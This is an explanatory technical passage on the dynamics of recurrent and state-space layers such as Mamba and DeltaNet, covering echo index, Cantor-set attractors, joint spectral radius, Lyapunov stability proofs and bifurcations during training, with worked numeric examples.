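Nonlinear networks can have more than one attracting response to the same input. Ceni and colleagues count these responses with the echo index. An input has echo index n if n complete trajectories attract nearby states uniformly in time, stay a positive distance apart, and together attract almost every starting state. A uniformly contracting affine layer has echo index 1 for every input, if we confine the states to a compact region as before.

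*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) uses a two-dimensional network to show how the echo index can depend on the input. The network's state follows x → 0.75x + 0.25 tanh(Wx + u), where W multiplies the first component by 1/2 and the second by 7/4. Input symbol 0 sets u to (0.25, 0.05), and symbol 1 sets it to (−0.25, −0.5). The components do not interact, and the second determines the number of responses.

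If symbol 0 repeats forever, the second component has attractors near 0.93 and −0.91, with a boundary near −0.07 between their basins. If symbol 1 repeats forever, it has a single attractor near −0.98. Starting from 0.93, ten 1s lower the component to 0.70, which is still above the boundary, so a run of 0s brings it back. It takes about 27 consecutive 1s to move it below the boundary, and Ashwin and Ceni estimate that about 30 are enough from any starting state in the upper half.

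A text with only short runs of 1s, separated by long runs of 0s, therefore has two attracting responses, one high and one low. A text in which runs of more than 30 ones keep occurring has only one. Ashwin and Ceni ran the network from 50 starting states on many random inputs. The states ended up in one or two groups, depending on the longest run of 1s and the shortest run of 0s.

The attractors for each symbol do not always determine the index. Ashwin and Ceni combine two maps so that a shift in one cancels a shift in the other, and the same method works with the tanh unit from the start of this reference. Symbol 0 applies x → tanh(2x) + 1, and symbol 1 applies x → tanh(2(x − 1)). Each map has one fixed point, near 2 for symbol 0 and near −1 for symbol 1, which attracts every state. Reading 01 applies x → tanh(2 tanh(2x)), which has attractors at +0.957 and −0.957. The repeating text 010101…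 therefore has two attracting responses, although each symbol repeated on its own has one. If the maps are affine, no repeated word can have two attracting responses.

A trained network can rely on several responses. Ceni and colleagues gave a network of 500 units two continuous signals and occasional pulses that switched a context on or off. The network had to output the first signal when the context was on and the second when it was off. After training, they removed the pulses and ran the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two moving responses, one for each context. The network therefore stored the context by following the corresponding response, while the signals kept both responses moving.

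They also point out that keeping a running sum modulo N from a given initial value requires several responses, because the same later inputs must produce N different answers, one for each initial value. If an affine layer has an attracting response, the trajectories from all N initial values merge, so the layer loses the initial value. It can keep that value only if the differences between trajectories do not shrink.

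A network can have fading memory and still have several possible responses to the same input. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) extends the definition of fading memory to such networks and proves that it holds for generic inputs, meaning all but a topologically small set. The set of possible responses then depends little on inputs from long ago, but those inputs can still affect which response the network follows.

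### The set of all reachable states

We can also look for an attractor that does not depend on the input, by collecting the states that the layer can reach across all inputs. *Attractors. Then and Now* (Zelik, 2022) describes pullback and uniform attractors for general systems that change with time. A pullback attractor is a set that moves with time, whereas a uniform attractor is one fixed set that states approach at a common rate whatever the input.

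If the alphabet is finite and every symbol applies a contraction, the maps form an iterated function system. Hart (1996), in *Iterated Function Systems and Recurrent Iterated Function Systems*, traces the name to Barnsley and Demko in 1985 and most of the results to Hutchinson in 1981. Hutchinson's central theorem, which Citizendium's *Hutchinson operator* summarises, concerns a finite set of contractions f_1, …, f_m. It establishes that exactly one nonempty compact set K satisfies

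K = f_1(K) ∪ … ∪ f_m(K).

The proof treats each compact set as a single point and measures how far apart two sets are by their Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (2026) explains that the operation that replaces a set by the union of its images is a contraction in this distance. The operation therefore has one fixed point, the set K, and repeating it from any compact set converges to K.

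The survey *Iterated Function Systems* (2022) credits Kolen with using the idea in 1994 to describe recurrent networks that process symbols. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo and Hammer, 2003) analyses networks with small initial weights, whose update is a contraction for each symbol, and proves that their states form fractal clusters even before training. *Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* (Mayer and Obst, 2022) builds on the same observation for echo state networks.

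### A worked example: the Cantor set

Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a simple affine machine that follows h → ρh + (1 − ρ)x. With ρ = 1/3 and a single input bit x, its two maps are

symbol 0: h → h/3, and symbol 1: h → h/3 + 2/3.

A Mamba channel discretized with the exact zero-order hold follows the same maps when |A| = 1, the step size is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and Bu equals the bit.

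Suppose the starting state lies between 0 and 1. Reading a 0 puts it in the interval [0, 1/3], and reading a 1 puts it in [2/3, 1]. After two symbols there are four intervals: [0, 1/9] for 00, [2/9, 1/3] for 10, [2/3, 7/9] for 01 and [8/9, 1] for 11. After n symbols there are 2^n intervals, each of length 1/3^n. As n grows, their union shrinks to the Cantor set, which is the attractor K of this pair of maps.

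The state, written in base 3, records the text. The first digit after the point is 2 if the latest symbol was 1 and 0 if it was 0. The second digit records the symbol before that, and so on. If the text ends in 0110 and everything earlier was 0, the state is 0.0220 in base 3, or about 0.296. Reading a 1 moves every digit one place to the right and puts a 2 in front, which gives 0.20220, or about 0.765.

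Texts that share their last n symbols lead to states at most 1/3^n apart, so states cluster by recent text. For contractions in general, Tiňo and colleagues bound this distance by ρ^n times the width of the state region, where ρ is the contraction factor of the symbol that contracts least. In Mamba, two texts must share a few more tokens before their transitions and writes match, because of the short convolution.

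Tiňo and Hammer also cover restrictions on which map can follow which. They represent the allowed successions as a graph in which each node has its own invariant set. The dimension of the union of these sets is at most the logarithm of the growth rate of allowed texts, divided by the logarithm of 1/ρ. For the unrestricted Cantor example, this bound is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If two 1s can't occur in a row, the number of allowed texts grows by a factor of about 1.62 per symbol instead of 2, and the bound falls to about 0.44.

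If decay is slower, with a transition above 1/2 and the writes adjusted so that the fixed points stay at 0 and 1, the two images of [0, 1] overlap and K is the whole interval. Different texts can then lead to the same value. Slow channels in a newly initialised Mamba have transitions near 0.99, so a single state number may not be enough to distinguish texts, but several numbers with different decay rates can still be enough.

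### What it means to store a bit

The tanh unit with w = 2 stores a bit by which of two attractors the state is at, while the Cantor example has only one attractor, K, and stores a bit by the state's position within it. The state is in the right-hand part of K if the latest symbol was a 1 and in the left-hand part if it was a 0. This bit sets the first base-3 digit of the state, and each new symbol shifts that digit one place to the right. After ten more symbols, two texts that differ only in that bit lead to states about 0.00001 apart.

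In exact arithmetic, the state still contains the bit, because the base-3 digits never disappear. In practice, precision limits how many past symbols a readout can recover. A readout with errors of up to 0.01 is guaranteed to recover only the last three symbols, and a 32-bit floating-point state keeps roughly the last 15.

Suppose noise moves the state from 0.296 to 0.4, which is outside K. Reading a 1 then takes it to 0.8 instead of 0.765, and the error keeps shrinking by a factor of three at every step, so the state returns to the path set by the input. But the trace of any earlier symbol shrinks by the same factor, because a stored bit and a noise error are both differences between trajectories, and P_t multiplies both. The bistable tanh unit also shrinks errors, but its two stored values stay 1.91 apart.

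### Does the moving attractor explain memory?

One reading is that "attractor" here is only a name for forgetting. Attraction guarantees that the starting state stops mattering and that two different histories become indistinguishable once they share a long enough continuation. The existence of an attractor doesn't show what a layer remembers or for how long. A layer with a transition of 0.5 has an attracting response to every text, and so does one with a transition of 0.999, but the second keeps information hundreds of times longer. The layer's memory is in the sum of past writes, and how long it lasts depends on the transitions that multiply them.

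The term "moving attractor" is also defensible because the concept explains why a recurrent layer gives reliable answers. Ortega and Rossmannek note that anyone running a network must start it at some moment, usually from the wrong state. State forgetting guarantees that the network eventually follows the trajectory it would have been on with an infinite input history. Old numerical errors disappear for the same reason.

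The set K also explains why recent symbols determine the broad position of the state and older ones only the fine detail. Tiňo and colleagues argue that this organisation lets even untrained networks predict symbols about as well as variable-length Markov models, which use longer contexts only where they help. In a selective layer, recency has to be measured in accumulated step size instead of tokens. A token with a tiny step size hardly changes the contribution of older symbols, so a layer can hold a value through many filler tokens.

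The term "attractor" is justified when describing reliability and the bias towards recent input, but not retention. Attraction preserves a bit in a bistable network that stores it as a choice between two attracting responses, but in an affine layer it shrinks the difference between the two stored values. Explaining how an affine layer remembers a particular token therefore requires tracking the write for that token and the product of the transitions after it.

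## Stability of a linear system that switches with its input

Two trajectories of an affine layer merge when the product of its transition matrices, P_t = A_t ⋯ A_1, tends to zero. If the input is constant, P_t is a power of one matrix and tends to zero exactly when every eigenvalue of that matrix has modulus below one. If the input changes, P_t may not tend to zero even when every transition matrix meets this condition.

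### Two matrices with zero eigenvalues

Suppose a layer has a state of two numbers and reads two tokens, whose transitions are

M₀ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M₁ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

M₀ doubles the second number, moves it to the first place and erases everything else. M₁ does the same in the other direction. All eigenvalues of both matrices are 0, and repeating either token sets any state to exactly zero within two steps.

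If the tokens alternate, a state of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) under M₁, then (4, 0) under M₀, then (0, 8), doubling in length at every step. This growth is possible because eigenvalues describe repeated multiplication by a single matrix. M₀ has only zero eigenvalues because its output always lies in the one direction that it maps to zero. M₁ doubles the length of vectors in that direction, and the eigenvalues of M₀ do not depend on M₁.

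### The joint spectral radius

The joint spectral radius measures the fastest growth that any order of the transitions can produce. Let the norm ‖A‖ of a matrix be the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Among all products of k transitions, take the one with the largest norm, take the k-th root of that norm, and let k grow:

r = lim max ‖A_(i_k) ⋯ A_(i_1)‖^(1/k) as k → ∞.

For a single matrix, r is the largest modulus of its eigenvalues. For the pair M₀ and M₁, r is 2. Debauche, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, cite the basic theorem that, for a finite set of transition matrices, every switching sequence drives every state to zero if and only if r < 1.

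They also report that even approximating r is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Comparing r with 1 is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every set of matrices.

In practice, engineers look for a common Lyapunov function, which is a function V(h) that is zero at h = 0, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every possible transition from a nonzero state. V need not be the length of the state. For example, the matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] takes (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so the length rises from 1 to 2.06. But V(h) = h₁² + 100h₂² falls from 100 to 29, and it falls by at least half from any other nonzero state.

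A common Lyapunov function must decrease under every transition matrix. For [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], the function needs a heavy weight on the state's second number, while for the transpose, [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]], it needs a heavy weight on the first. No function decreases under both matrices, and alternating them multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps, although all their eigenvalues are 0.5.

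The usual search covers quadratic functions V(h) = hᵀPh, where P is a positive definite matrix. Rubbens, Wang and Jungers (2021), in *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees*, state that r ≤ γ if AᵀPA ⪯ γ²P for every transition A, where X ⪯ Y means that vᵀXv ≤ vᵀYv for every vector v. They add that some stable systems have no quadratic function that works for every transition, so a failed search does not prove instability. The best quadratic bound can exceed r by a factor of up to √n, where n is the size of the state. For n = 16, a best bound of 0.9 proves stability, but with a best bound of 1.2, r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2.

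### Why every Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 layer contracts

Diagonal transitions avoid this difficulty. Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so they commute and no coordinate affects another. The joint spectral radius of a finite set of them is the largest modulus of any entry. Repeating the transition that contains this entry achieves that growth rate, and no other sequence exceeds it.

In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 all these entries are below 1. This is enough to guarantee stability in the first layer, which has finitely many modes. A deeper layer can receive infinitely many different inputs, and its entries might come arbitrarily close to 1, so guaranteeing its stability also requires a lower limit on the step size.

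The step size is Δ_t = softplus(w·v_t + c), where w and c are learned weights. If the vector v_t never exceeds a length R, the number inside the softplus is at least c − |w|R, so

Δ_t ≥ Δ_min = softplus(c − |w|R) > 0.

Mamba blocks normalise their inputs, which bounds v_t for any fixed weights and so keeps the step size Δ_t above a positive limit in each channel. Let Δ_min now be the smallest of these limits and A_min the smallest |A| in the layer. Every transition then multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most exp(−A_min Δ_min), a fixed number below 1. Because of this uniform contraction, the effect of the starting state in every Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer decays to zero for any input sequence, in exact arithmetic.

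The guaranteed rate can be very slow. If the number inside the softplus can fall to −10, Δ_min is about 0.000045, and with A_min = 1 a difference is guaranteed to halve only within about 15,000 tokens. At −20, the guaranteed halving time is more than 300 million tokens. exp(−Δ|A|) is then so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the computed difference may not shrink at all.

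Mamba-3 rotates pairs of numbers in its state. These rotations preserve length, and rotations of the same pair commute, so Mamba-3 also contracts uniformly if its decay α_t stays below some fixed number less than 1.

### DeltaNet and other non-diagonal transitions

When the key k has length one and β lies between 0 and 1, DeltaNet's transition, I − βkkᵀ, multiplies a vector's component along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. No product of such transitions can lengthen a vector, so the growth produced by M₀ and M₁ cannot occur. With a longer key, the transition can lengthen vectors. If kᵀk were 3 and β were 0.9, for example, the transition would multiply the component along k by −1.7.

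With two or more dimensions, DeltaNet's joint spectral radius is exactly 1, because repeating one key preserves everything perpendicular to it. The layer therefore doesn't contract uniformly over all texts, but it can still contract on a particular text. For example, with β = 1, a text could alternate between two keys at 45 degrees, k₂ = (1, 1)/√2 and k₁ = (1, 0). Reading k₂ changes the difference (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5), and reading k₁ then changes it to (0, 0.5), so each pair of tokens halves the difference. Either key repeated alone would preserve some differences forever, so checking the eigenvalues of each key's matrix separately would miss this contraction.

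A step with β between 0 and 1 leaves a vector unchanged if it is perpendicular to the key and shortens it otherwise. A stretch of text therefore shrinks every difference that is not perpendicular to all of its keys. If the keys span the whole space, every difference shrinks. If such stretches keep recurring with keys and β values from a finite set, the influence of the layer's starting state fades to zero. How long DeltaNet retains information therefore depends on which keys the text contains, whereas in Mamba it depends only on accumulated step size.

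A layer with unrestricted non-diagonal transitions has neither protection, so its designer has to limit the norms of the transitions or find a common Lyapunov function.

### The Lyapunov exponent of one coordinate

Uniform contraction gives a worst-case rate. The Lyapunov exponent gives the average rate along the text that the layer actually reads. In one Mamba coordinate, T steps multiply the difference between two trajectories by exp(−|A|S), where S is the sum of the step sizes. Taking the logarithm of this factor, dividing by T and letting T grow gives

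λ = −|A| × (long-run average of Δ).

A diagonal layer has one such exponent for each number in its state. With the default values A = −1 to −16 and an average step size of 0.01, a Mamba-1 channel has exponents from −0.01 to −0.16. The largest is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which depends on the smallest |A| and determines how fast a general disturbance fades. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* analyses how the same property of A, called the spectral abscissa (the largest real part of its eigenvalues), affects training stability and generalisation to other sequence lengths.

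The exponent is a poor guide to how long a layer holds a value, because rare resets can dominate the average. If |A| = 1 and Δ is 0.001 for 99 tokens in every 100 and 5 for the hundredth, the average decay rate is 0.051 per token. Steady decay at that rate would halve a value every 14 tokens. Instead, 91% of the value remains after the 99 tokens with small Δ, and the hundredth token removes almost all of that.

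### Checking the proof for Mamba

In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) proved that a Mamba layer's maximal Lyapunov exponent is never positive, so small rounding errors cannot build up exponentially as the layer processes a text. This mattered in practice because the official Mamba code came with advice against training in reduced precision.

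The proof uses the calculation above. The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is the diagonal matrix exp(Δ_t A), so the product of these derivatives over many steps is the exponential of the sum of the Δ_t A terms. The coordinate with the largest product determines the exponent, which equals that coordinate's entry of A times its average step size. Since no entry of A is positive and no step size is negative, the exponent is at most zero.

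The argument is sound for a disturbance of the state, except that it assumes the long-run average exists. Halloran and colleagues allow A and Δ to be zero, but the code computes A as minus an exponential and Δ as a softplus, so neither is zero in exact arithmetic. With bounded inputs, this gives a stronger result, because the exponent is at most −A_min Δ_min, which is strictly negative.

A maximal exponent of zero doesn't settle whether nearby trajectories converge, so they are less accurate in writing that when the exponent is zero or below, such trajectories "ultimately converge to the same fixed point or periodic cycles". The map h → h has exponent zero, and its trajectories never approach one another. The earlier multipliers of 1 − 1/(t + 1)², which leave half of any initial difference, also have exponent zero. Multipliers of t/(t + 1) have exponent zero too, but they shrink every difference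 to zero.

A strictly negative exponent makes trajectories converge to one another, but they need not approach a fixed point or a cycle if the input is not periodic. Instead, they approach a single time-varying trajectory determined by the text. In the Cantor-set example, where every transition is 1/3, the exponent is −ln 3 for every text, but the state never settles into a repeating pattern if the bits don't.

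The theorem also covers a small change to the current input, although the exponent comes only from derivatives with respect to the state. The conclusion still holds for one altered token, because once that token has left the convolution window, both runs use the same transitions and the remaining difference between them shrinks. Reduced precision is different because it alters the input and the step size at every token.

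Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of reduced precision by comparing scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at full precision and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Without further training, switching to FP16 changed accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. Switching to BF16 changed it by 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. After fine-tuning, the changes were 0.10 for Mamba and 0.14 for Pythia in FP16, and 0.18 for Mamba and 0.28 for Pythia in BF16.

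These results show that reduced precision is usable with Mamba, but they do not test the exponent. Exam accuracy depends on the whole model, and fine-tuning changes the weights, while the exponent is defined for fixed weights. The abstract of the later journal version of *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* attributes the robustness to Mamba's recurrent dynamics. The theorem rules out one way Mamba could have failed, but it does not explain why Mamba did slightly better than a Transformer, which has no recurrent state.

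### Disturbing the input instead of the state

Adding a small number to the state changes nothing else in the layer, and later transitions shrink it. Changing a token changes the step size, the write and the readout together. Let a_t and b_t be the multiplier and write of one coordinate in the original run, and mark those of the disturbed run with a prime. The difference e_t = h′_t − h_t follows

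e_t = a′_t e_(t-1) + (a′_t − a_t) h_(t-1) + (b′_t − b_t).

The first term is the old difference, which shrinks as before. The second comes from the altered gate and is proportional to the stored value. The third comes from the altered write.

Suppose a coordinate with |A| = 1 holds the value 1 while the layer reads filler tokens that write nothing and have step size Δ = 0.001. If we add 0.01 to the state, the difference shrinks to 0.0037 after 1,000 tokens. If we instead alter one token so that its step size becomes 5, the stored value drops from 1 to 0.007. The original and disturbed runs still converge afterwards, but only as fast as the original run loses the value. This contraction is not error correction, because it does not restore the lost information.

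Small disturbances can have a large effect if they occur at every token. Adding 1 to the number inside the softplus at each token raises Δ from 0.001 to about 0.0027. After 1,000 tokens, the coordinate then holds 0.07 instead of 0.37.

*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (2026) addresses both the size of the state and its sensitivity to the input. It proves that bounded inputs give bounded outputs by treating the selective scan as samples from a fixed continuous-time system. We can see why this works in one coordinate under the exact zero-order hold, where

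h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + (1 − a_t) B_t u_t/|A|.

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and B_t u_t/|A|. If the state starts at zero, its magnitude never exceeds the largest |B_t u_t|/|A|, whatever the step sizes. With the write term in the released code, a similar argument gives a limit of (1/|A| + Δ_max) times the largest |B_t u_t|. This is much tighter than the general limit for contracting maps, which is the largest write divided by one minus the contraction factor. With |A| = 1 and step sizes between 0.000045 and 5, the tighter limit is 6 times the largest |B_t u_t|, and the general limit is about 110,000 times.

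The paper's two-term robustness bound grows linearly with sequence length. The equation for e_t shows how this can happen. If each step adds at most q to the difference and the multipliers are only known to be below 1, the difference after T steps is at most qT. If the multipliers are also at most some ρ < 1, the difference never exceeds q/(1 − ρ). For Δ_min = 0.000045 and |A| = 1, qT is smaller than q/(1 − ρ) up to about 22,000 tokens, so the linear bound is still useful under uniform contraction.

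Such a bound also needs a limit on the size of the inputs. Since the input multiplies itself through Δ, B and C, a small relative change matters more when the input is large. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, 2026) analyzes Lipschitz bounds, which limit the change in output per unit change in input, for the complete Mamba network. The paper uses Mamba to predict how a machine will respond to control signals, and its controller tracked a reference on a physical laboratory device. The tracking result concerns a whole feedback loop, whose stability does not follow from the stability of the layer alone.

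### Energy conditions and input-to-state stability

In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026) use separate symbols for the input's two roles. A selection signal x sets the coefficients, and a driving input u is written into the state. In Mamba, the same token supplies both. They work in continuous time and measure the state with a storage function V, which is analogous to energy.

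A system is passive if V never rises by more than the energy that the driving input supplies, measured by the product of input and output. It is strictly dissipative if it also loses energy at a rate of at least β|h|², for some β > 0. With u = 0 this gives dV/dt ≤ −β|h|². If V lies between k₁|h|² and k₂|h|², it follows that dV/dt ≤ −(β/k₂)V, and therefore

|h(t)| ≤ √(k₂/k₁) exp(−βt/(2k₂)) |h(0)|.

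The bound holds for every selection signal. The difference between two trajectories with the same input text obeys the equation with u = 0, so the effect of the initial state decays exponentially.

Their input-to-state stability theorem does not require the passivity condition. It assumes a bounded B and a common quadratic Lyapunov function that decays at some minimum rate for every selection value. The size of the state is then at most an exponentially decaying multiple of its starting size, plus an amount that depends on the largest |u| so far. Mamba's diagonal A meets the decay condition with V = |h|² when time is measured by accumulated step size. Because Δ has a positive minimum, there is also a minimum decay rate per token.

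The theorem holds for every pair of signals x and u, so it covers the case where both are the same token. In that case, it bounds the size of the state. It also bounds the effect of changing u while x stays fixed, because the system is linear in u. It does not bound the effect of changing a token, because that also changes x, which alters the gates.

The passivity condition is much more demanding. Zubić and Scaramuzza assume that passivity can be proved for every selection signal with one quadratic function V = ½hᵀQh, where Q may vary with time. They write this as a matrix inequality with a zero block on the diagonal. Any matrix that satisfies the inequality must also have zeros beside that block, so QB = Cᵀ for real matrices. The same Q would therefore have to turn the write vector into the readout vector for every possible token. Mamba computes B_t and C_t with separate learned maps, so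 its architecture does not guarantee this. Mamba's direct path from input to output, which their continuous model omits, can loosen the requirement. Zubić and Scaramuzza do not expect every Mamba to satisfy the condition.

This assumption implies "irreversible forgetting". The rank of Q cannot increase with time, so once V assigns no energy to some direction of the state, that loss of rank is permanent. While a direction has no energy, the readout cannot respond to it for any selection value. They note that this matters mainly when β = 0, because under strict dissipativity every direction has energy.

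They illustrated the idea with a simulation, described in detail in the earlier version of the paper (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025). A state of three numbers decays slowly for five seconds. The system then switches for five seconds to a mode in which the third number decays at a rate of 15 per second. That number falls almost to zero and does not recover when the system switches back.

But the simulation has no input. Decay at that rate for five seconds multiplies the third number by about 3 × 10⁻³³, and without a write it cannot grow again. A Mamba layer that erased a value would also lose it, but the layer could write a new value to the same coordinate at the next token and read it out.

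Zubić and Scaramuzza also turned a discrete version of the matrix inequality into a training penalty. They applied the penalty to the Mamba part of a forecasting model on seven datasets, with four forecast lengths each. It cut the average violation from 0.036 to 0.003 and changed the error on clean data by at most 0.018%. The largest violation fell only from 2.60 to 1.90, so even the penalised models did not satisfy the condition everywhere, although their Mamba layers contract by construction. When they corrupted the inputs with noise, spikes or missing blocks, the penalty improved measures of the internal state but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

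## Bifurcations, during training and as the input changes

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, but in a nonlinear network a single step can create or destroy an attractor and so abruptly change the network's behaviour. Eisenmann and colleagues credit Doya with first pointing this out, in 1992, for networks with a single unit.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, return to Doya's example, a unit that follows x → 5σ(x) + b, with a bias b that training can adjust. If σ is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the unit has a single attractor at a high value of x when b is above −2.34. Its only attractor is at a low value when b is below −2.66. Between these two thresholds it has both attractors, and a repelling point separates their basins.

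Suppose the unit's state is at the upper attractor while training lowers b. The attractor moves down until, at b = −2.66, it meets the repelling fixed point at 0.96 and both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. The state then falls to the remaining attractor at −2.12.

If s is the slope of the update at a resting state x*, then the gradient of x* with respect to b is 1/(1 − s). As b approaches −2.66, where the attractor vanishes, s approaches 1 and the gradient grows without limit. The bifurcation also means that no value of b makes the unit rest between −0.96 and 0.96, so training that adjusts only b cannot produce a resting value such as 0.5.

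A constant input enters this update in the same way as b, so changing the input can also remove an attractor, even when the weights are fixed.

Doya suggested that such crossings cause exploding gradients, but Pascanu and colleagues argue that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. If the unit is already at the lower attractor when the upper one vanishes, it stays there. While both attractors exist, a tiny change in b can move the basin boundary past the unit's starting state, so that the unit ends up at the other attractor even though no attractor has appeared or vanished.

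### A proof for piecewise-linear networks

Eisenmann and colleagues proved a link between bifurcations and gradients for networks of the form z → Az + W max(z, 0) + c, where max(z, 0) replaces negative entries of the state with zero. The update is affine as long as no entry changes sign, so a network of M units has up to 2^M regions, each with its own affine map.

Their first theorem concerns an attracting fixed point or cycle that goes to infinity while one of its eigenvalues tends to +1. They call this a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, and the theorem states that it makes the loss gradient tend to infinity for every starting state in the basin. A second theorem covers border collisions, in which a fixed point or cycle meets the border between two regions and its behaviour changes. In this case the gradient tends to zero, as it also does when a fixed point's eigenvalue reaches −1.

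To find these events in real networks, they built a search algorithm called SCYFI. It guesses which region each state of a cycle lies in, which leaves a set of linear equations to solve. If the solution lies in the guessed regions, the algorithm has found a true cycle. If not, it guesses again, using the regions where the solution fell. An exhaustive search for a cycle of length k would have to check about 2^(Mk) combinations of regions. In two-unit networks, the number SCYFI tried grew roughly linearly with k.

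They first trained two parameters of a small network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. The loss jumped wherever the training path crossed a bifurcation curve. They then trained a network with 20 hidden units on the membrane voltage of a rodent neuron. In the well-trained network, the neuron's spiking corresponded to an attracting cycle of 39 states. The loss jumped several times during training, and at one of these jumps they used SCYFI to identify a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, where the network lost the behaviour it had learned and its state diverged to minus infinity.

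The theorems establish that certain bifurcations produce extreme gradients, but not that most loss jumps come from bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues report that earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, whereas Rehmer and Kroll observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

Eisenmann and colleagues also studied a remedy, generalized teacher forcing. During training, it mixes the network's state with a state inferred from the data, which gets weight α. If the norms of A and W add to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. For r = 1.25, α has to exceed 0.2.

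The later paper *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* follows a network of 81 units as it learns six random patterns by a Hebbian rule, which adjusts each connection according to the joint activity of the two units it links. Freezing the weights at successive moments turns the network into an autonomous system with ordinary attractors. Bifurcations create and destroy the attractors that store patterns. The same kinds of bifurcation account for sudden forgetting, both within one set of patterns and after a switch to a new set. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) develops a mean-field theory of recurrent networks that learn slowly from feedback, describing each network by its average statistics.

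### What an affine update does at modulus one

An affine layer is like one of these regions without borders, so it can't have border collisions. Its behaviour can still change when an eigenvalue reaches modulus one. For h → ah + 1, the fixed point 1/(1 − a) is 10 at a = 0.9 and 100 at a = 0.99. At a = 1 there is no fixed point, and at a = 1.01 there is one at −100, which repels every other state.

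| Eigenvalue reaches | Affine update at the crossing | Affine update beyond it | What a nonlinear network can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | the fixed point is at infinity, or a line of fixed points appears | states move away from the fixed point | two new attractors, as in a pitchfork |
| −1 | infinitely many two-step cycles, none attracting | states alternate with growing swings | an attracting two-step cycle |
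| a complex pair of modulus 1 | states circle the fixed point, and no circle attracts | states spiral outwards | an attracting loop |

In a tanh network, the slope falls as the state grows, so the growth eventually stops and a new attractor can form there. An affine update has the same slope everywhere, so nothing stops the growth. The crossing still counts as a bifurcation because it destroys an attractor, but it cannot explain how a layer acquires several stored values.

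Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 cannot reach the crossing, because their transitions lie strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite weights. If |A| = 1 and z is the number inside the softplus, the transition equals 1 − σ(z), which approaches 1 only as z goes to minus infinity. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding makes the transition exactly 1 once z falls below about −17. Every stored value is then a fixed point if nothing is written to the state.

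A purely recurrent Mamba stack has a single resting state for each repeated token. Training can move that state and change how fast other states approach it, but in exact arithmetic it cannot create a second one. The same holds if we fix the weights and vary the input continuously from one token's embedding to another's. Mamba-3's eigenvalues also cannot reach magnitude 1, because its rotations preserve length. DeltaNet's eigenvalues of 1 stay at exactly 1 whatever its weights, so training does not move them across this boundary.

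Pascanu and colleagues discuss a similar restriction in nonlinear networks, where penalties on the recurrent weights can keep the largest eigenvalue below 1 and so prevent exploding gradients. But the network then has only one attractor, and anything it stores decays exponentially. Mamba has the same restriction but can vary the rate of decay from token to token.

### Steep gradients without a bifurcation

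Close to the boundary, a layer can be very sensitive to small changes in its transition a. If b stays fixed, the fixed point b/(1 − a) changes with a at the rate b/(1 − a)². *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models* (Smékal, Smith and colleagues, 2024) derives a training equation for a that contains the same factor 1/(1 − a)².

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, analyze h → ah + x with independent random inputs of variance 1. The state has variance 1/(1 − a²), and its derivative with respect to a has mean square (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³. The last two columns of the table give the square roots of these quantities.

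| a | Steps to lose half | Fixed point for b = 1 | Its derivative in a | Typical state, random input | Typical derivative in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10,000 | 7.1 | 501 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 22 | 15,800 |

All these quantities grow smoothly, and the dynamics don't change qualitatively at any value of a below 1. The derivative grows because a change in a alters every update, and a layer with a longer memory accumulates the effects of more updates. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the "curse of memory". It makes gradients explode even though the system stays stable, so a steep loss is poor evidence for a bifurcation.

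They propose two remedies. One scales the input down as a approaches 1, and the other trains a parameter ν with a = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal steps in ν change a by less and less as a approaches 1. Mamba's update contains versions of both. Under the exact zero-order hold, lowering Δ brings the transition closer to 1 without moving the fixed point, Bu/|A|. Lowering |A| does move it, but the code trains ν = log|A|. The derivative of Bu/|A| with respect to ν is −Bu/|A|, so a change of 0.01 in ν moves the fixed point by about 1%, regardless of how long the memory is.

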